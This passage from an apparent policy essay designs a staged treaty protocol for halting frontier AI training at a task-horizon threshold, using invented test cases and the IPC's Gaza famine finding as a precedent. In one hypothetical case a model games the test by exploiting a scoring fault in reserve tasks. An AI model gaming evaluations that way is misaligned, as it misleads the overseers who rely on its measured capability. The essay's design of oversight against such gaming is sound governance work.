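If the next leading model is 2.5 months away, the growth factor is about 1.6. With an eight-hour threshold and an interval that extends a factor of two either side of the estimate, the warning would come at an estimate of 2.5 hours instead of 4, about six months before the frontier reaches the threshold. The body would have more time to prepare tasks, but it would also issue warnings about models that are far below the threshold. These early warnings seem acceptable because a warning does not restrict training.

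When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, usually with stronger security and limits on deployment. The company may test more often or adjust the alert threshold if progress speeds up. If the model is far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the company may respond by updating the alert threshold instead. That is sensible for an internal alert, but under a treaty a developer should not be able to change a threshold it has just crossed.

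In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" to its Frontier Safety Framework. These cover significant risks below the critical ones, with proportionate safeguards, and are a precedent for warning before a critical level is reached. The framework gives no numerical alert thresholds, and reaching a critical level does not automatically stop training. For models that could automate AI research, it requires adequate security before further development, but its deployment safeguards apply only to external release and high-risk internal use. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the thin governance section and the reliance on the company's own judgement, so the framework is not a precedent for who should make the rulings.

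### Four models through the protocol

Suppose the threshold is eight hours and a new leading model arrives every 2.5 months. First tests are uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and the body issues warnings without the extra allowance for growth. A retest uses the 83 reserve tasks, which get about twice the weight of the first test. All the estimates are invented.

| Model | Month | First estimate and interval | Combined result after retest | Rulings |
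|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.5 h (2.3–9) | No retest | Warning |
| 2 | 2.5 | 9.2 h (4.6–18.4) | 6.9 h (4.6–10.4) | Provisional finding, then back to warning in month 3.9 |
| 3 | 5 | 10.5 h (5.3–21) | 9.5 h (6.3–14.2) | Provisional finding, then panel, then back to warning in month 6.8 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 15 h (7.5–30) | 14.3 h (9.6–21.5) | Provisional finding, then full halt in month 8.9 |

The warning about model 1 doesn't restrict its developer, and the body uses the next eight weeks to prepare the reserve tasks. Model 2 tests above the threshold, so its developer has to stop scaling up. On the reserve tasks alone, the model's horizon is six hours. The combined estimate falls below eight hours, and the restrictions end after six weeks. The upper end of the estimate's range is still above the threshold, so the warning remains.

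The retest does not settle model 3's case, because its combined estimate is above eight hours but the lower end of the interval is below. Reviewers then find that the model exploited a scoring fault in several reserve tasks. Without those passes, the combined estimate falls to 7.7 hours. The panel publishes this explanation and returns the model to the warning stage. Model 4 needs no panel, because the lower end of its combined interval is 9.6 hours.

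If a body had ruled after one test, the upper-end rule would have halted training in month 0, and the best-estimate rule in month 2.5, over a model that the retest cleared. The lower-end rule would have let all four models pass, because none reached 16 hours on its first test. If the panel was wrong about model 3, however, the staged protocol halted training about two months late.

### How the famine classification works

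The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership that rates hunger crises in more than 30 countries, already issues graded findings on uncertain data. The IPC (2024) classifies an area as being in famine when it crosses three thresholds:

- At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished.
- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from the combination of malnutrition and disease.

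A finding of famine "with solid evidence" requires clear and compelling evidence on food, malnutrition and deaths. For famine "with reasonable evidence", analysts need clear evidence that the area has crossed two of the three thresholds, and must reasonably judge that it has probably crossed the third. Both count as famine. Analysts can also project famine as the most likely outcome in the coming months. They can report a "risk of famine", which the IPC does not treat as a classification, if famine would occur only in a realistic worst case.

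A committee of independent experts reviews any finding of famine before the IPC publishes it. A review can start when a country's analysts find famine or cannot agree, when the IPC's central support unit is concerned, or when a partner organisation asks for one. Disagreement among the analysts therefore does not block a case. The IPC leaves formal declarations of famine to governments and international agencies, which separates the technical finding from the political declaration.

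### The Gaza finding of August 2025

In Gaza, the committee's conclusions moved both up and down the scale. It found a risk of famine in December 2023, projected famine in the north in March 2024, and found a risk of famine again that June, according to a table by the World Peace Foundation (2024). According to an IPC alert of 29 July 2025 on ReliefWeb, most of the Gaza Strip had reached the famine threshold for food consumption, and Gaza City had reached the threshold for malnutrition.

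The review began on 4 August, and the IPC Famine Review Committee published its *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025) on 22 August. The committee found famine with reasonable evidence in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, and projected that it would spread to two more governorates by the end of September. It estimated that child malnutrition in Gaza Governorate was doubling about every four weeks. At that rate, malnutrition would have risen by more than half during the 18-day review. By comparison, the longest AI task horizon currently grows by about 12% in 18 days.

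The evidence on deaths was the weakest. Gaza's health ministry had attributed 240 deaths to malnutrition by 15 August, and the recent average was six a day. The committee argued that these reports missed deaths at home and deaths from injuries that malnutrition had kept from healing. It inferred from the spread of malnutrition and the collapse of health care that the area had passed the mortality threshold.

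The IPC Famine Review Committee judged conditions in North Gaza similar to or worse than those in Gaza Governorate, but had too little information to classify the area. FEWS NET (2025), a famine early-warning network, noted that famine there was possible. Any system that requires evidence can fail to reach a finding when data are missing, so a party that controls access to the data could avoid a finding by withholding them. An AI agreement could prevent this by placing an untested model at the same stage as its developer's last tested one.

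### The objections and the committee's reply

On 27 August, Israel asked the IPC to retract the finding (Reuters, 2025). Israel's detailed case is in *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025), by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and COGAT, the Israeli defence body that coordinates aid to Gaza. Much of the argument concerns the malnutrition threshold. The 30% threshold applies to surveys that compare children's weight with their height. No such surveys existed for wartime Gaza, so the committee used measurements of children's upper arms, which have a separate IPC threshold of 15%.

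Critics accused the IPC of quietly lowering its standard. In a statement quoted by The Jewish Chronicle, the IPC replied that it had used the same protocols in every earlier analysis of Gaza. Its public fact sheet gave only the 30% figure, which made the accusation easier to believe.

Whether 15% was the right threshold for Gaza was harder to settle. The committee relied on nine surveys from the Middle East in which malnutrition was typically 1.9 times as common when measured by weight and height as when measured by arm. Dividing 30% by 1.9 gives a threshold of about 16%. COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calculated a ratio of 1.3 from the same data, which gives about 23%. The choice of ratio could therefore decide the ruling, as the bias correction could for Soviet nuclear tests.

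In December the IPC Famine Review Committee defended its choice of a 15% threshold in *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025). It acknowledged that different ways of calculating the ratio give somewhat different answers, but said its method supported 15%. It added that exceeding 15% does not prove famine without other evidence, and that it had used the same threshold in four earlier reviews without finding that level of malnutrition.

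Israel also objected to the data, saying that the full set of July screenings showed malnutrition of 12.2% and that the IPC had admitted on 30 August that the figures in the report's annex were not the ones the committee had used. The IPC Famine Review Committee explained that the database changed almost daily and that it had requested half-monthly figures to follow a fast-moving situation. It found that the differences had no significant effect on the results, and argued that the screenings probably understated malnutrition because many left out children already in treatment.

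COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued that a famine in Gaza City alone should have caused 100 to 200 malnutrition deaths a day, far more than anyone had reported. The committee's reasons for expecting undercounting are plausible, but they do not show how many deaths were missed. The finding was labelled "reasonable" rather than "solid" because of that uncertainty.

A representative survey could have settled much of this. Aid organisations planned one during the ceasefire of early 2025, but fighting resumed before they could carry it out. Alex de Waal, a famine scholar, told the BBC that Israel did not permit humanitarian data collection and then complained about the quality of the data.

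The United Nations (2025) announced in December that, after a ceasefire in October and better access for aid and trade, a new analysis had found no area of Gaza in famine. The committee did not retract its August finding, which still stood as a description of conditions at that time. A treaty body should similarly distinguish between lifting a restriction because circumstances have changed and withdrawing a ruling because it was wrong.

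### A formula, a panel or both

A formula is fast and predictable, and nobody can lobby it. But it would have applied METR's faulty regularization penalty to every model until someone noticed, and it would count a pass gained by exploiting a scoring error the same as a legitimate one. A panel can catch such errors, but a losing party can attack its members, as Israel did when it accused committee members of partisan statements.

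The protocol combines them by letting the formula settle clear cases and leaving the rest to a panel. For this to work, the panel's discretion needs limits. On the day it rules, the panel should publish its reasons and the exact data it used, which would have prevented the argument over the annex. It should move a model by only one stage at a time. It should also need a large majority to depart from the formula in a clear case, such as when the panel finds a mistake in the code.

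Deadlock is a greater danger in an AI agreement than in a famine review, because the parties may include the home governments of the companies under review. Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council with the United States and China as its first members. If each could veto a halt, either could protect its own companies without winning the scientific argument. Under the agreement, the formula's result should therefore take effect if the panel misses its deadline. For a case in the panel's range, that result is a halt, because the combined estimate is above T and the interval is narrow enough for the best-estimate rule.

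Political pressure will be strongest where a technical finding triggers a halt. The IPC avoids some of this pressure by leaving declarations to others, but an AI body that did the same would give governments another chance to delay. Choosing the panel before any case arises would help, as would letting each party reject a few candidates then but none later.

### Evasion between stages

A warning also tells a developer that restrictions may be coming. In the 3.6 months that typically separate the warning from the crossing, the developer could finish a larger training run, publish a model's weights or move work to a country outside the agreement. Applying the provisional duties to any run already under way would remove the gain from rushing. The body could also require developers to give notice before publishing the weights of any model under a warning.

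Evasion can also be slower, as in Gaza. The IPC Famine Review Committee describes a repeated cycle in which restrictions on supplies worsened hunger, an alert or analysis led to more supplies, and restrictions returned a few months later. Its August report had warned that small, brief gains could delay action while leaving people more vulnerable to the next collapse.

An AI developer could withdraw a model during a retest and submit a slightly different version as a new one. To prevent this, the new version should start at the stage its predecessor had reached and keep the original deadline. Only a test result or a panel ruling could then end a provisional finding.

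The cycle also makes warnings hard to judge afterwards. The committee argues that a famine projection is effective, not inaccurate, if it prompts action that prevents the famine. That is reasonable, but it means the absence of a famine does not by itself show that the projection was wrong. A treaty body would face the same difficulty if it warned a developer who then stopped at a task horizon of seven hours. It could still check its measurements by retesting a random sample of the models it had warned about, including ones that never came near the threshold.
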